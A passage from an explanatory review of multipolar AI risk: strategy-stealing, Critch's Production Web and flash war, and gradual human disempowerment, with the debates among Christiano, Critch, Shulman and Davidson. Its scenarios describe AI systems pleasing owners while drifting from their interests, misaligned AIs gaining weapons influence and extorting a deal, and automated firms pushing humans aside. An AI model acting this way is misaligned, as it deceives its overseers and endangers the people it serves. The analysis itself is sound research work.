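Governments can relieve such pressure at home through regulation and liability law, but no authority can do the same between countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their speed put it at a disadvantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted countries to agree on shared rules and on ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. They also wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers and ethicists who already worked on AI policy.

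It is not always clear which risks count as structural. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That fits the railways much better than the engineers who turned off a brake. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that if the category covers any risk with especially important structural causes, its boundaries will be vague. This is a bigger problem for people who want to sort risks into three separate categories than for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who offered structure as an additional way to look at accidents and misuse. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes.

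In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch counted structural risk among the successes of earlier thinking about processes that don't depend on particular actors. But he thought Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid little attention to "control loops", the feedback that keeps such a process going when somebody resists it.

The Uber case shows what he found missing. Suppose the engineers had left the brake on, the car had performed worse in demonstrations, and the chief executive had closed the project. A less cautious company might then have taken Uber's place. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained why the engineers gave in to the pressure, but not whether it would have continued if they had refused. If it would have, persuading one company to be careful achieves little; otherwise, a few careful companies might be enough.

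### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler had already described the specialised AI services that Shah raised against Dai's argument in a book-length report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, in January 2019. Drexler (2019) argued that highly capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. People could instead have a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing an engine. One service would develop new services. A translation system might know a lot about history and chemistry, but developers who optimize it for quality and efficiency would have no reason to let it use computing power for anything except translation.

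Drexler thought this would make a takeover by a single AI easier to avoid, but listed several remaining dangers. People could use the services to build dangerous agents or to do harm in other ways. Services that work as intended could threaten jobs, privacy and military security. Others could "please the people they harm", as addictive games already do. He also warned that connected services might together start to behave like an agent nobody designed, and said this needed further study. The agents that attacked Hugging Face support that warning, since each had only a bounded task.

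Drexler was more optimistic than Christiano about competition. He thought it would push people to let AI make fast, tactical decisions, such as steering a missile. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from, so leaders would have little reason to give up control. This works only if they can tell good options from options that merely look good. Drexler argued that developers can build advisers that aren't optimized to win acceptance, but he conceded that competition might still favour appealing messages, as it does in Christiano's first story.

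Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler thought his overall model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected. Companies do sell AI as a service for particular tasks, but one general model often powers many of those services, so a bounded task doesn't guarantee a narrow system.

### Counting the flash crash

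These works would focus on different parts of the 2010 flash crash. Manheim would focus on the trading programs, which together moved the market in a way their designers hadn't expected. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would ask what made the firms hand their trading to such fast machines. Drexler would see a set of bounded services in a field where, as he noted, speed favours giving control to AI.

Critch and Krueger's report cites neither Drexler nor Zwetsloot and Dafoe, although it thanks Dafoe for editorial feedback. It added to all of this earlier work a separate count of the people and the machines. Manheim's scheme can treat ten firms with one program each the same as one firm with ten programs, if the programs behave alike, but only the single firm could switch off all ten by itself.

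## The strategy-stealing assumption: when the number of parties should not matter

Six months after *What failure looks like*, Christiano described a condition under which the number of parties should not affect how much of the future people keep. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he imagined that AI with goals of its own controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. One might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving purposes people like.

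That follows if people can match whatever the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with about the same resources has an analogous strategy that wins them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. People need this because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants paperclips already knows.

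Money is the simplest case. If an unaligned AI makes a fortune by trading shares, an obedient AI can trade in the same way and put the profits in its owner's account. Christiano thought an obedient AI could also copy most other ways to gather resources.

### A borrowed proof

The name comes from a proof in game theory which, applied to noughts and crosses, shows that the second player has no strategy that always wins. Suppose there were one. The first player could put a cross anywhere, ignore it, and then use that strategy as if they were the second player. If the strategy called for the square they had already taken, they could put a cross in any other free square, because an extra cross never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

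Christiano's argument also relies on symmetry, but in a game with many players who all move at once. It uses a theorem that Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, proved in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares.

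Suppose there are 100 players, 99 people and one AI that chooses its action by some very clever rule. If each person independently follows the same rule, the players are all in the same position, so they have the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so the AI's expected share is 1% and the people's combined expected share is 99%. The people don't have to be cleverer than the AI or coordinate with one another.

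If the AI's side had ten players acting together, the other 90 could form nine groups of ten, and each group could follow the same joint plan. The guarantee is weaker when the players don't divide evenly into groups, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that this weaker guarantee can't be improved. For example, suppose five people start with $2 each and choose red or blue, and then everyone in the larger group pays $1 to everyone in the smaller group. Two allies who always choose different colours end up with at least $5 of the $10, whatever the other three do. The other three are 60% of the players but can't be sure of getting more than half of the money.

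A minority has no such protection. Suppose 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who pick the most popular number share the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a random number, each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of picking it, so the 51 take almost all of the prize.

For people who hold a large majority, though, the argument's conclusion is the same whether one government owns all 99 units of resources or 99 owners each have one. It is also the same whether the AI's unit belongs to one system or to a thousand that share a goal. Only resources count in the argument, so the number of parties can matter only where the assumption fails.

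### Eleven exceptions

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The last column of the table is an inference from his descriptions.

| Failure | Why people can't match the other side | Fewest parties it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | They can't build capable AI that does what they want | One owner, one AI |
| Value drift | Later generations want different things | No AI |
| Other alignment problems | Institutions with some kinds of goals work better than others | Several institutions, no AI |
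| Human fragility | People need food, air and protection from disease | One owner with an obedient AI, one hostile AI |
| Persuasion as fragility | Changing what an owner wants redirects the owner's AI | One owner with an obedient AI, one manipulator |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to spread by argument | Two groups of people, no AI |
| Value-sensitive bargaining | Some parties can make threats that others can't | Two parties |
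| Recklessness | Some parties don't mind risking the world | Two parties |
| Unity and coordination | AIs with explicit goals may cooperate more closely than people can | Several owners, one or more unaligned AIs |
| Simulations | Civilisations like ours may exist in simulations, where other strategies might work | Unclear |
| Other preferences | People also care about things besides long-run influence | One owner, one unaligned AI |

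Most of these failures require a rival of some kind, but few require several people or institutions to delegate to AI. Christiano considered alignment the most important failure, and it can occur with just one owner and one AI. If every smart AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

Even a short delay in getting obedient AI could leave people with a much smaller share of resources. Suppose the unaligned AI starts with 1 unit of resources and doubles them every month, while people's 99 units stay the same until they have an equally good AI that obeys them. If that takes six months, the unaligned AI has 64 units by then, or 39% of the total. From then on, both sides' resources double every month, so people never regain the lost share. If it takes seven months, the AI has 128 units, which is a majority, and the theorem no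 longer gives people any guarantee.

Christiano thought a large human majority could stop the minority from doing something bad, so he didn't expect it to rely on copying in practice. The number of delegators matters much more for stopping the minority than for copying it, because one government with all 99 units could shut down the AI in the first month, while 99 owners would first have to agree.

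### Goals with an advantage

The failure closest to Christiano's first story, about measurable goals, involves institutions. He wrote that society might end up pursuing "generalizations of short-term metrics" if big groups of people are much more effective when they do so. He included the word "generalizations" because a pure focus on short-term metrics could correct itself over the very long run.

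Such an advantage would help make the losses in the first story lasting, because whoever pursues a proxy would also gain the resources that others need to change course. If trial and error can train an AI to raise profits but not to make citizens wiser, a person who wants profits has a strategy that a person who wants wiser citizens can't copy. Even if they start with equal resources, the first will gain resources faster. The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden made this connection in a comment on Christiano's post, grouping the failures of alignment, institutions and coordination together because they all make it easier to gather influence for some goals than for others.

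In the invented police example, strategy-stealing would require honest force A to suppress complaints for a few years, win back its budget from force B, and then return to preventing crime. But its residents would suffer in the meantime, and its share of the budget would start to shrink again as soon as it stopped suppressing complaints, unless force B had stopped too. Christiano recognised this kind of problem. He wrote that if some agents have strong scruples about how they gain resources, agents without scruples could pull ahead, unless the majority agrees to crush the unscrupulous ones.

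He worried less about institutions than about AI. A company with 10,000 people may be much smarter than any one person, mostly because its staff and shareholders benefit from helping it, and most of its influence goes to compensating them. Bureaucracies can seem detached from anyone's wishes, but they are bad at defending themselves and acquiring resources. This is less reassuring in his first story, where the company's work no longer depends on people who need wages.

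The failure of unity comes from Dai's argument about AIs that merge, as Christiano acknowledged. The AIs act as one coalition, but people who still don't know what they want may be unable to form 99 equally efficient coalitions. A single owner of the human side wouldn't have this problem, so having several delegators matters here.

Christiano thought people had adequate solutions. They could divide the proceeds of joint projects fairly, let members veto certain uses of them, or hold a lottery. If ten owners each put in 9 units, each still gets 9 on average, but the winner can plan with all 90. Few people would enter, though, if they thought someone else might win and use the prize to harm them. Christiano acknowledged that such arrangements work much better among people who trust one another or want similar things.

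### Bodies, minds and threats

An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague. People can't make the same threat in return, because machines don't catch diseases, but people might threaten the AI's power supply instead. Christiano acknowledged that machines also rely on complex infrastructure, which could be a greater or lesser weakness than people's reliance on ecosystems.

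People can also be manipulated. If an obedient AI does "whatever Paul wants", an enemy can redirect it by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under strict controls, but Christiano thought people might refuse to accept such restrictions. He considered it more important that some ideas spread more easily than others, because this could matter before powerful AI exists. For instance, it might be easier to persuade people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to adopt subtler values.

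Taylor's theorem also doesn't account for threats, because it assumes a unit-sum game, in which players can only divide the prize. In the real world they can also destroy it. Suppose one party has 99 units and another has 1, and the smaller party threatens to destroy everything unless they split the total equally. If it carried out the threat, it would lose 1 unit and the larger party would lose 99, so the larger party might prefer to give up 49. The larger party could make a similar threat, but it would risk 99 units to gain 1. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem was but could "imagine it being a big deal". It can arise with only two parties, both of whom could be human.

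Christiano was less worried about reckless parties, because he thought it was much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Dai replied that some people want to end all life, for example to prevent suffering, and could build AI to do it. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

A rival that values expansion for its own sake would also be hard to match. A paperclip maker, like people, wants to have resources left over at the end, so the two might agree not to waste them in a race. An AI that wants only to spread has no reason to accept such a deal, because it would rather use more energy to reach each galaxy a little sooner. How much this matters depends on the physics of space travel. Over a billion light-years, a probe at 99.99% of the speed of light arrives about 900,000 years before one at 99.9%, but it needs a little over three times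 the energy. If even the faster probe needs only a tiny fraction of a galaxy's energy, people could match it and still keep nearly everything.

### Doubts about obedience

Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can act as if it were and then look at the ways it could fail. With this assumption, he could give alignment research the more modest goal of building obedient AI that is as good at gaining flexible influence for people as unaligned AI is at gaining it for itself.

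Dai doubted that an obedient AI could do this. In his comments on the post, he described a chess player playing against a superhuman machine. The player can tell that the machine is getting into better positions but can do nothing about it except hand every move to another machine that plays only to win. He thought people who stay in charge of their AI would similarly hold it back whenever they didn't understand a plan or didn't see that a resource was valuable.

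Christiano answered that the obedient AI can use the same planning methods and the same knowledge about how to gain influence as its rival, without having to watch and copy the rival. It can get its owner into a good position and ask later what the owner wants to do with that position. If the owner expects the kind of resources the rival gathers to be more useful, then the owner wants the AI to gather that kind too. Dai's objection still applies if people insist on approving each step. Christiano's answer requires them to trust an AI whose plans they may not be able to follow, so the assumption depends heavily on solving intent alignment first.

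Dai also suggested that the most efficient way to gain power might involve mass suffering, perhaps inside the AI's own computations, or that an unaligned AI might choose such a method so that decent people couldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible. He added another failure, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. With 99 separate owners, a few are likely to make this mistake, but each would lose only one unit, whereas a single owner could lose everything.

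Shah agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting one another would probably keep at least 99%. But he didn't see how the world would reach that position. In the scenarios that worried him, people fail to solve alignment, deploy unaligned AI anyway, and lose most of their resources to it. He could imagine the 99% case in a multipolar world with gradual progress, where most developers succeed at alignment and a few build unaligned AI by accident or out of malice. The argument's conclusion may not depend on the number of owners, but its starting assumption is most plausible when there are many.

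In a later review, Hubinger called the strategy-stealing assumption a great framework for working out what has to happen for AI to go well. But when 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on, the median was 28%, and only four put it above 50%.

### Dividing space three ways

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) illustrates the threat problem with a story. The United States has an aligned AI called Elara-3, while two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained influence over weapons in other countries, including China. The misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over the world at 10% and would probably lose an all-out war. But Elara-3 dreads the death and destruction of such a war, and like the people it serves, it would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything.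 The misaligned AIs care little about Earth and offer to leave it alone, and in return they get three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

By Christiano's argument, the stronger side should have kept more than half. It is not obvious that the stronger side would give up so much. If people had a 90% chance of keeping everything by fighting, they should prefer a guaranteed quarter only if they valued it at more than 90% of the whole, or if the war would be terrible enough to make up the difference. Both are plausible when the alternative to a deal includes engineered plagues. Kokotajlo, who works at AI Futures Project, took the scenario seriously but found it a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war.

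One hostile AI is enough to make the threat. But Agent-4 gains much of its power to threaten by offering its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen of them refuse American inspections and start using Agent-4. A single world government would have had no rival to fear, and Agent-4 would have had nowhere as useful to go after the Americans shut it down.

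The symmetry can break even when the rivals aren't hostile. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes a model in which several AIs share their output with people, and each AI's resources grow only from the output it keeps. If two AIs start out equal, the one that gives more to people grows more slowly, even if both care about people to some degree. The more generous AI could match its rival's growth only by giving people less.

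## The Production Web and the dispute over obedient systems

An AI that gives less to people can outgrow one that gives more. In March 2021, Critch described similar pressure on companies leading to human extinction. He had helped devise the four kinds of delegation the year before, so his story shows what he thought a many-to-many catastrophe could look like. Christiano and other critics asked whether such a catastrophe could happen if each company's AI did what its owners wanted.

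### How the web grows

The main story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with competing technology companies that sell "management assistant" software. The software analyzes a company's cash flow, working methods and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all their work, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

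The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with new factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch called a "production web", which can run without outside suppliers. One member turns the management software into an engineering assistant that can improve the original. Within a few years, programs and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

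Each company aims, loosely speaking, to maximise production in its industry. Its exact goals are hard to know because they lie in a huge network of parameters that developers trained to produce good business results. Because banks run by people are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare and consumers are getting plenty of very cheap goods.

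By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, gradually run out.

### A different cast with the same ending

Critch retold the story with changes. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would mean a civil war against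 the companies and everyone who depends on them.

The fastest version takes little more than a year. A company invents a digital currency and releases free software for organisations that bargain and make deals by themselves. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. They give away houses and cars, which weakens opposition. At the start of the second year, three of the organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more a day until its resources run out. Even if every factory shut down after one day, the tenth generation would contain nearly 10 million.

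People die out in every version of the Production Web story. Critch used the term "robust agent-agnostic process", or RAAP, for a process that tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because the group keeps going if one person wanders off, and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead along the way. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

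Competition keeps the Production Web on course in the same way, and is the kind of control loop that Critch found missing from earlier work on structural risk. Suppose an industry has ten companies of equal size. One automates everything and grows by 20% a year, while the other nine keep people in charge and grow by 5%. After 20 years, the automated company has 62% of the industry. Persuading nine of the ten companies to keep people in charge therefore doesn't keep people in control of the industry, whichever company is the exception. But if a tax or a shared rule held the automated company's growth to 6%, its share would be only 12%.

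Critch thought that both kinds of remedy were valuable and probably necessary. One is to give every agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside. The other is to reduce the pressure to produce and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He also thought some of these processes could protect people, such as a market in which regulators compete to find good ways of controlling AI.

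He thought a single dominant agency could also cause human extinction by covering the Earth with factories, but that competition made this more likely because it favours whoever produces fastest.

### What an obedient company would do

In the comments under the post, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that the management software in these stories fails its owners, as the AI does in older stories about one machine. Christiano had the same impression. He wrote that a company whose AI obeyed it would also automate, trade quickly and produce as much as it could, but would at some point use the proceeds for its shareholders. He asked which decision would go against the shareholders' interests. If food and oxygen were running out, he argued, an obedient AI should work as hard to secure them as other machines work to secure electricity. It should also readily explain to the board where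 things were heading.

Critch answered that the board would have told the automated chief executive not to wait for such meetings. In the story, the system at first has regular "alignment check-ins" with the board. These slow the company down, so the board tells the system to manage without them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach a deal, partly because of antitrust law. Each system satisfies its own company well enough to stay in use, but the systems' combined effect destroys all the companies.

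Christiano considered it a textbook case of misalignment when a system keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting ever further from what the owner wants. He thought exactly this would happen if people made no progress on alignment and put existing machine learning systems in charge of companies.

Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about the word "aligned". Christiano asked whether a system was aligned, while Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to round "almost" up to "completely". He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is very different (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). The comparison supports his story only if small errors build up uncorrected, so a lot depends on whether the check-ins continue.

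A commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were picturing different kinds of check-in. If a small team could complete a check-in in a couple of days, a system that worked without check-ins would start out only slightly misaligned, as Critch thought. If each check-in took a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, Christiano's description would fit better. Christiano's later story, in which people audit their machines successfully for years before the audits fail, suggests that he expected checking to become very hard.

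Carl Shulman thought that governments would step in. The leading powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. AI advisers obedient enough not to lie about an approaching extermination would tell these powers' leaders that they and everyone else were going to die. Only a few governments would have to agree on a slowdown, and they could sacrifice a lot for it and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

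Shulman accepted that competition was the main reason people might give poorly aligned systems so much freedom. He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks. But he expected reasonably good one-to-one alignment to remove most of the danger. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually loosen their control over AI until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

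### Obedient generals that make mistakes

Critch's post also contains a much faster story, the "flash war". Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons and retaliate with total annihilation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a variant, the AI systems don't control any weapons and people make the final decision, but their governments have publicly ordered them to retaliate and the faulty system gives them false information.

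One commenter adapted the story to answer Shulman. In this version, leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems that are trying to serve them but are worse at strategy than everyone believes. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats and, in good faith, convince the leaders that these are the safest policy. When something sets the threats off, the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene, or the leaders think their best chance is to leave the systems in charge. The systems keep fighting because they are bad at bargaining and can't tell how determined the other side is.

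This scenario fits Christiano's definition of intent alignment, since a system can try to do what its operator wants and still be incompetent. It also requires at least two countries. Shulman objected that leaders would have to hand over complete and irreversible control to systems that were bad at the job. He thought an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should be able to forecast that its policy might end in disaster.

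The commenter was less sure that leaders would judge the systems correctly. Leaders might see AI outperform people in many other fields and assume it was just as good at avoiding war, especially if they were rushing to keep up with a rival. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The exchange concluded that obedient systems could still lead to catastrophe, but only if people seriously misjudged what those systems can do.

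### What it costs to care about people

In the Production Web, parties that want only to acquire more resources outcompete parties that also want other things, such as people having good relationships with their children (Critch's example). Christiano thought that this would happen far too slowly to matter. He wrote that if the average saver put aside 99% of their income and he put aside only 95%, his share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

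The fall is smaller still if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. Christiano's wealth would then grow by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and he would keep 69% of his original share. He wouldn't lose half of it until the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

The answer is very different with a bigger handicap. The table shows what happens to a party that starts with a small share of the world while the rest of the economy grows 10,000-fold.

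| Growth rate of the slower party | Growth of its wealth | What remains of its share |
|---|---|---|
| 96% of the others' rate (savings of 95% against 99%) | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| Half the others' rate | 100-fold | 1% |
| Half the others' rate until the economy has grown tenfold, then the same rate | 3,200-fold | 32% |

Critch and Christiano therefore disagree about how large the advantage of ignoring human values is and how long it lasts. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but he worried about the early period, when several powers would be competing and those that cared least about people could quickly get ahead. He also expected the cost of coordinating to be high. Christiano expected the total disadvantage of respecting human values to be small unless alignment itself turned out to be hard. This is close to his strategy-stealing assumption, since people who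 want something other than growth can still invest as much as those who want only growth. He added that taxes usually take much more from high savers than this advantage would give them. Countries with low taxes might gradually win out, but he thought this would happen even more slowly, and that seizures in war typically shift wealth much faster.

### A culture within a culture

Critch tried to show where a bigger advantage might come from by imagining two competing cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a subculture called A′ begins to put efficient business first. The change is so subtle that the leaders of A and B see no reason to meet about it. A′ comes to dominate public debate in A and makes A more productive, for instance by automating whole companies. By the time A is powerful enough to threaten B, A's leaders are too weak to suppress A′. B then lets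 a similar subculture of its own grow to keep up.

In this version, the technology obeys the members of A′, who don't care enough about humanity's survival. The fault lies with some of the delegators, so making their AI more obedient wouldn't help.

Christiano asked why A′ would outgrow people in B who cared about human flourishing but still invested their money. Critch thought those people might gain influence most easily by copying A′ or investing in it. Processes like A′ would then spread through both cultures. Because these processes all have a simple goal, such as more production, they might cooperate with one another more easily than the two cultures could. Critch drew on Dai's argument that groups with the same goals coordinate better.

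Christiano wanted a concrete mechanism. Suppose the United States and China both have industries that make widgets. American firms that give their methods to Chinese firms for free do worse than firms that charge, and competition eliminates them. If American firms instead sell their methods for the best price they can get, they are doing what the United States would want. He saw no reason in either case for the two industries to cooperate better than the two countries do.

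Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both would gain. The motor and pump makers in the earlier example could do that. But obedient companies would make the same deal, and the extra profit would go to their owners. Critch also worried that the parts of a company best at quick deals would gradually take it over, and that these parts would also care least about people. He gave no detailed example of this happening between rival industries, so Christiano's question remained largely unanswered.

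Rohin Shah thought the story would no longer be very plausible if people became much better at either coordination or intent alignment. His best guess was that an extra technical researcher could do slightly more good by working on intent alignment. Critch agreed that either improvement would help, but he wanted newcomers to study multi/multi delegation because very few of the people worried about extinction were working on it.

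### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave a broader account of gradual failure. It argued that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. Krueger, Critch's coauthor on the delegation report, helped write it. In 2019, its lead author, Jan Kulveit, had given reasons for "careful optimism" about Christiano's stories.

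Kulveit and colleagues started from the fact that these institutions currently serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to do the work, and Kulveit and colleagues thought this dependence might matter even more. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Most people have money to spend because businesses need their work, and businesses have to satisfy them to get that money.

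States depend on people too. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Countries that live on oil revenue show what can happen when a government depends less on its citizens' work. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and it has less need to listen to everyone else.

An invented example shows how automation could change a government's incentives. Suppose a state collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from citizens' work. Cutting schools and healthcare would save 10 units but make citizens 30% less productive, which would lose the state 24 units of tax. A ruler who cares only about revenue wouldn't make the cut. Now suppose AI companies pay 90 units and citizens pay 10. The cut would still save 10 units but lose only three, so the same ruler would make it, even though the AI companies may be following every instruction.

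The argument about culture is similar. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, and those that destroyed their followers' communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology going without depending on human followers. A small, mostly harmless precedent is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and it became easy to produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

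Several pressures push people out of these roles. Companies and states that insist on human decisions fall behind. AI can be copied in moments, while a human expert takes years to train. Automation also speeds up when people expect it. If students think AI will soon do most legal work, fewer will train as lawyers, and law firms will have even more reason to buy AI.

The change may begin before machines fully replace people. Sharma and colleagues pointed out that people who work alone will probably first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values.

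Kulveit and colleagues warned that relying on healthy institutions to repair the others can simply move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people have money again, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. If the state also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Meanwhile, companies can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

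The outcome could be mild or severe. In "relative" disempowerment, people are richer than ever but have little say in where society is going. In "absolute" disempowerment, they can't secure basic necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring how many important decisions AI makes, taxing its revenue, requiring human oversight, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But they expected limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps and wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

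They quoted both of Christiano's stories, the delegation report, and a later version of the Production Web as earlier work. They presented Christiano as arguing that a sudden loss of power was unlikely, which isn't quite right, because his second story ends in one. They also quoted Critch's much gloomier 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction.

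*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents. This classification fits the account here, but it doesn't settle how many owners the agents must have. The ruler in the tax example, for instance, could govern the whole world and still lose interest in the schools.

### Would everyone lose power?

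The main objection was the one Christiano and Shulman had raised against Critch. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that all humans could lose power if each AI system did what its designers intended and making it do so took few extra resources. He expected people to ask their AI what was going to happen, and to change course if it predicted that they would lose everything. He thought self-interest would keep at least some humans in control, even if people never learned to cooperate.

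Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) made the case in more detail. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but income still goes to the people who own the companies and machines, and their AI can invest it for them. Governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned. People with money would also keep some control over culture, because they would decide which films, news and companions sold well. All this could leave a few people with nearly all the power, which Davidson considered a serious danger. But he guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

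He found it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the top AI companies would lose control. There are only dozens of them, they would have truthful advisers, and they would meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

Kulveit thought this overestimated how much leaders control. Prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them, he argued, and most AI systems will serve institutions too. His example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from offices that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a lot of say in the collection and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has much to do with it.

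A commenter replied that the British kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a slow drift. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two. The commenter acknowledged that writers had also persuaded some aristocrats to give up power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues feared from AI-made culture.

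Another co-author of the paper thought leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler could accept a deal that offers a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI takes over. If enough rulers took such deals, others would have to do the same to keep up, even if they cared about what came later. Critch's boards likewise knew what they were giving up each time they cancelled a check-in.

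Truthful advice may also fail to help people who don't want to hear it. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, was torn between the two sides. He suggested that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences won't make them wiser, because people sometimes prefer to avoid hard questions or keep comfortable beliefs. An AI could insist on the truth, but then its developers would be deciding which of the user's wishes count. Byrnes also pointed out that stopping a race requires nearly everyone to cooperate. If half of the important decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty and the other half thought the idea was stupid, the race would continue.

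The cost of supporting people also came up again. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone takes about 1% of the world's output. Another commenter answered that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take closer to all of it. After 10,000-fold growth, even that level of comfort would take only 0.01% of output. As Critch had argued, the hard part would come earlier, when an owner could still earn noticeably more by giving people's land and energy to machines.

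Davidson looked for a version of the argument he could believe, and found one more convincing than he expected. In this version, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and AI that isn't quite aligned but doesn't seek power. People come to think it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects, and they prefer systems that play down the long-term risks. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share shrinks. He compared this to Christiano's first story, perhaps with somewhat better alignment. But he doubted that this halfway state would last, because millions of AI systems working on alignment would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be much more dangerous.

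The critics are in a stronger position on one point. Neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues described in detail how all leaders could lose power even if each had a capable, truthful and loyal AI. Their argument is much more convincing when applied to ordinary people, who may own little and have influence mainly through their work.

### Fighting back

Davidson also thought that people could deal with much of the problem when it appeared, because a gradual loss would give them time to understand it. That depends on whether they can still act by then. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence over important decisions and permanently lacking any realistic way to get it back. A society that had handed most of its decisions to AI but could still take them back would meet only the first condition.

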